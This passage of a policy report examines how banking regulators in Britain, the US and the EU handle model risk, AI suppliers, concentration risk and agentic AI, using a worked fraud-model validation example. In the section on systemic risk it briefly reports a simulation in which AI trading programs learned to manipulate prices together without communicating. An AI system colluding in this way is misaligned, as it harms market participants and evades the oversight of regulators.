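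Britain's equivalent is SS1/23, a statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It has applied since May 2024 and sets out similar steps, but the PRA also expects a named senior manager to be responsible for the whole process. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) limits SS1/23 to banks that calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Other banks still have to manage the risks of their models, but the detailed expectations don't apply to them.

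### What would a validator ask about a fraud model?

Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent. The model catches 90% of the frauds, or 900, and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 999,000 honest payments, or 4,995. It therefore raises 5,895 alerts, of which about 15% are right:

900 / (900 + 4,995) ≈ 15.3%

This share is low mainly because fraud is rare. If the number of frauds halved, the share would fall to about 8% with the same model. Overall accuracy is even less informative. The model classifies 99.5% of payments correctly, but a model that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

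A validator would ask how the alerts affect staff and customers. If an employee needs ten minutes to check each one, 5,895 alerts take about 980 hours. A bank that handles a million payments a day would need more than 120 people working eight-hour shifts to check them. If it blocked the flagged payments automatically instead, it would inconvenience nearly 5,000 honest customers every day.

The validator would also want to see the results at other thresholds. Suppose the bank flags only payments with a higher risk score:

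| | Current threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 900 | 800 |
| Honest payments flagged | 4,995 | 999 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 15% | 44% |

The higher threshold misses another 100 frauds but spares 3,996 honest payments, or about 40 for each extra fraud missed. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much money the frauds involve. If the 900 frauds caught at the current threshold average £200 and the 100 it misses average £5,000, the model catches 90% of the frauds but only 26% of the stolen money.

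The figure of 1,000 frauds also needs checking, because some victims never notice or report a fraud. If there were really 1,200 and the model missed all the extra ones, it caught 75%, not 90%. The bank could get better evidence by phoning customers about a random sample of payments, including some that the model did not flag.

Finally, the errors may fall disproportionately on one group of customers. Suppose people who recently moved to the country make 50,000 of the payments, all honest, and the model flags 4% of those payments. This group accounts for 5% of the payments but 2,000 of the 4,995 false alerts. The average error rate of 0.5% does not show this disparity.

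### Do the rules cover generative AI and agents?

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their latest joint survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, on 26 October 2026. In it, 86% of responding firms said they used AI, up from 75% in the 2024 survey, but the two samples differ, so the trend is approximate. Worldwide, 81% of firms surveyed for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* were adopting AI.

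Generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems in the British survey, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. At most 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive jobs such as executing trades or starting payments. Most banks therefore still have time to agree on tests before agents move much money.

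The American guidance does not help them do that. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance keeps the main steps but leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers the fraud model but not a chatbot that explains the model's alerts to staff. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it, but they can act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

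The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's model risk handbook and its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future". In September, state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to that of the federal agencies, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

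The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners that uses the administration's new name for AI. It advises examiners to give more weight to the consequences of a failure than to the sophistication of the technology. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

That is a sensible way to rank agents, but the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out. An examiner can ask why an agent can move money without approval, but cannot cite the bank for violating the framework.

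SS1/23 remains in force in Britain. Its definition of a model includes qualitative output, so a language model's text can count, whereas the American definition covers only methods that produce quantitative estimates. The PRA kept the 2023 statement technology-agnostic but deliberately included factors relevant to AI, according to Financial Institutions News. The PRA (2026) amended it in April, but the change concerned the models that banks use in stress tests, which the PRA now assesses against SS1/23 instead of an older statement, as Lagan explains in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*.

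The British rules may cover language models without specifying how validators should test them. In October 2025 the PRA discussed AI with 21 firms, and in its slides, *MRM AI and ML Governance Review 2025* (2025), it asked whether frameworks under SS1/23 were sufficient. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that industry participants later told the Bank of England that traditional validation was under strain.

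Human review is also hard to scale. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, the bank needs about 42 full-time reviewers. It will probably check a sample instead, and the sample should include every decision that would be hard to reverse.

The British approach is still better, because under it a bank cannot take an important tool out of model risk management by replacing a predictive model with a generative one. American regulators reasonably worry that rules written for credit models would produce a lot of pointless paperwork. They could have avoided this by keeping the inventory, ranking and independent review for all AI, and leaving the choice of tests open.

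### When another company owns the model

Outside suppliers provide 39% of the AI systems in the British survey and 53% of those that firms consider highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of outside systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). A supplier can undermine every step of model risk management, often unintentionally.

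| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Inventory | An update adds AI to software the bank already uses, and nobody lists it |
| Ranking | Staff start using a general-purpose model for more important work |
| Validation | The supplier keeps the code and training data secret, and the training data may include the bank's test cases |
| Limits on use | The supplier gives an agent new abilities |
| Monitoring | The supplier changes the model, so earlier results no longer describe it |
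| Withdrawal | Several services depend on the model, and the bank has no substitute |

The American guidance accepts that a supplier may withhold its code, data and methods. It suggests that banks learn what they can about the model's design and check its results. This can work well for a model that stays the same, but much less well for one that changes without notice.

Suppose the supplier updates the fraud model and the share of frauds it catches falls from 90% to 70%, while the false alarm rate stays the same. Alerts fall from 5,895 to 5,695, a drop of 3% that staff could easily mistake for a quiet day, but missed frauds triple from 100 to 300. The bank may not find out until customers complain weeks later. If the update had doubled the false alarms instead, staff would have had nearly 11,000 alerts to deal with and would have noticed the same day.

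The bank can protect itself by replaying 1,000 old frauds through the model every night. After the bad update, the model would miss about 300 of them instead of 100, and the bank would know by morning. Like the waterworks, it should keep its test cases secret from the supplier and renew them regularly.

A bank's contract with its AI supplier should require notice of changes to the model and let the bank stay on the old version until it has validated the new one. Many AI developers already sell date-stamped versions of their models, but they eventually retire them, so a bank can only delay revalidation.

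### Risks that no single bank can see

Ten banks might each use a fraud model that has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the models fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is practically zero. The chance rises to 1% if all ten banks use the same model from one supplier. Each bank's own risk is 1% in both cases, so even an excellent validator inside one bank would see no difference.

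Banks already depend on a few cloud companies, which also host many AI models. The three largest accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that British firms reported in 2026, compared with 73% of reported cloud providers in 2024, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*. These figures don't measure how badly each firm would suffer without its providers, but an Amazon Web Services outage in October 2025 disrupted Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, among many others.

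Similar trading models create a related problem. Suppose 20 funds each hold £500 million of the same bonds, and each has a model that sells a tenth of them when the price falls by 2%. One fund selling £50 million would barely move a large market, but all 20 together would sell £1 billion within minutes, which could push the price down further and trigger more sales.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes hedge funds that pursue similar strategies in several government bond markets, and suggests that their sales helped push up French borrowing costs. Funds can adopt similar strategies without AI, but AI could make this more common if many funds train models on the same data or ask the same language model for advice.

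Trading programs may also learn to cooperate. 凤凰网 reports that when Wharton School researchers simulated AI programs trading with one another, the programs could end up manipulating prices by repeatedly responding to each other, without communicating. A regulator would find it hard to prove wrongdoing because no person agreed to anything. The simulation is much simpler than a real market, and firms such as JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater still do not let AI decide trades by itself.

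### Who supervises the suppliers?

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, report major incidents and test their systems. Their contracts for important services must include rights to inspect the supplier and a way to leave. An AI model that a bank uses over the internet normally counts as a technology service, so these rules apply to it even though DORA was not written for AI.

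DORA also lets European regulators directly supervise suppliers they designate as critical. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The list did not include specialised AI developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic, although many banks use these developers' models through the cloud companies.

Regulators can demand information from a critical supplier, inspect it and make recommendations. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion a year, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million over six months. Regulators cannot impose these penalties on a supplier for ignoring a recommendation, but as a last resort they can make banks stop using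 that supplier.

Britain's regime for critical third parties has also been in force since January 2025. The Treasury designates companies whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can then require them to test their services, report incidents and provide information. These powers apply only to designated companies, and by January 2026 the Treasury had not designated any.

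A 1962 law allows US bank regulators to examine some companies that provide services to banks. The regulators don't have a public list of critical AI and cloud suppliers like the EU's.

Supervising suppliers directly saves hundreds of banks from asking the same company the same questions. But it could also make banks complacent if they treat a supplier's designation as a certificate of quality. A regulator may confirm that a cloud company can recover from a fire, but the bank would not know from this whether the fraud model running on that cloud still catches 90% of frauds.

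### Stress tests and the Treasury Committee

Supervisors use several kinds of exercise to check whether banks could survive a technical failure. In 2024, the European Central Bank (ECB) required 109 banks to explain how they would recover if an attack destroyed the databases of their core systems, and asked 28 of them to carry out a real recovery test as well. The Bank of England's 2022 exercise tested how firms would respond if an attack corrupted payment data. Neither exercise simulated an AI failure, but a compromised AI agent could cause the same damage.

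In other exercises, a red team attacks a bank's live systems using the methods of real criminals. DORA generally requires the most important firms to undergo such a test at least every three years. That interval now looks too long. Open models are only months behind closed ones in hacking skill, so a bank that passed in early 2026 could face several generations of better-equipped attackers before its next test.

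In its January 2026 report, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. As well as the FCA guidance discussed earlier, it called for AI-specific stress tests and for the Treasury to designate critical AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026.

The regulators have long held that their existing rules on consumer protection, accountability and resilience already cover AI. The Bank and the PRA described their plans in a letter to ministers on 1 April, summarised in TLT's *Bank of England and PRA set out plans for safe AI innovation*. They plan to hold more meetings with firms, repeat their AI survey and make AI a supervisory priority, according to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*. A consortium of regulators and firms would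 also report on its work, which covers dependence on a few suppliers and whether AI could spread a crisis faster.

These plans are useful, but most of them only collect what firms say they do. An exercise would show what happens when something fails. The Bank could ask every large bank to list the services that would stop if the most widely used AI supplier were unavailable for three days. It could also give every trading firm the same hypothetical fall in prices, ask what its models would sell, and add up the answers. Neither exercise requires forecasting how capable AI will become.

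### What supervisors asked for after Mythos

Mythos Preview's release in April 2026 was followed by an emergency meeting with bank chiefs. By June, American regulators were asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October three of the regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking more specific questions about whether banks used Chinese technology, whether agents helped to defend their networks, and whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

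These details come from anonymous sources, but there is other evidence that AI threatens banks. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks.

State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, now have their own list of questions, documents and risk levels for examining AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The list matters because most of those banks are far below the $30 billion size that the federal guidance is aimed at. Small banks are also more likely to buy their AI from a supplier and less likely to employ anyone who can test it.

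At the same time, federal regulators were making it harder for examiners to criticise banks. In August the OCC (2026) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued a final rule on unsafe practices and "matters requiring attention", the formal notices regulators use to tell a bank to fix a problem. Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged regulators to scrap the stricter standard for criticism because it could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

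The regulators wanted examiners to concentrate on the most serious problems. That is reasonable in general but works badly for cybersecurity, because a weakness usually costs a bank nothing until someone exploits it. An examiner who must wait for evidence of financial harm will often act too late.

The Bank of England and the ECB have been pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, according to Anand and colleagues. This is a good priority because if attackers find new flaws faster than banks can repair them, some attacks will succeed, and the damage will then depend on how quickly a bank can restore clean data.

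In November, British regulators also published practices for dealing with software flaws, warning that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack. The practices are not binding and are separate from the regulators' consultation on cyber rules, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out the regulator's expectations for AI agents and addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

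Most of the new measures are therefore questions, advice or pressure, but supervisors can demand more without new AI rules. Since March 2025, large British banks have had to show that they can keep disruption to each important service within a time limit they set themselves. A supervisor could ask a bank to prove this with its main AI supplier's service switched off.
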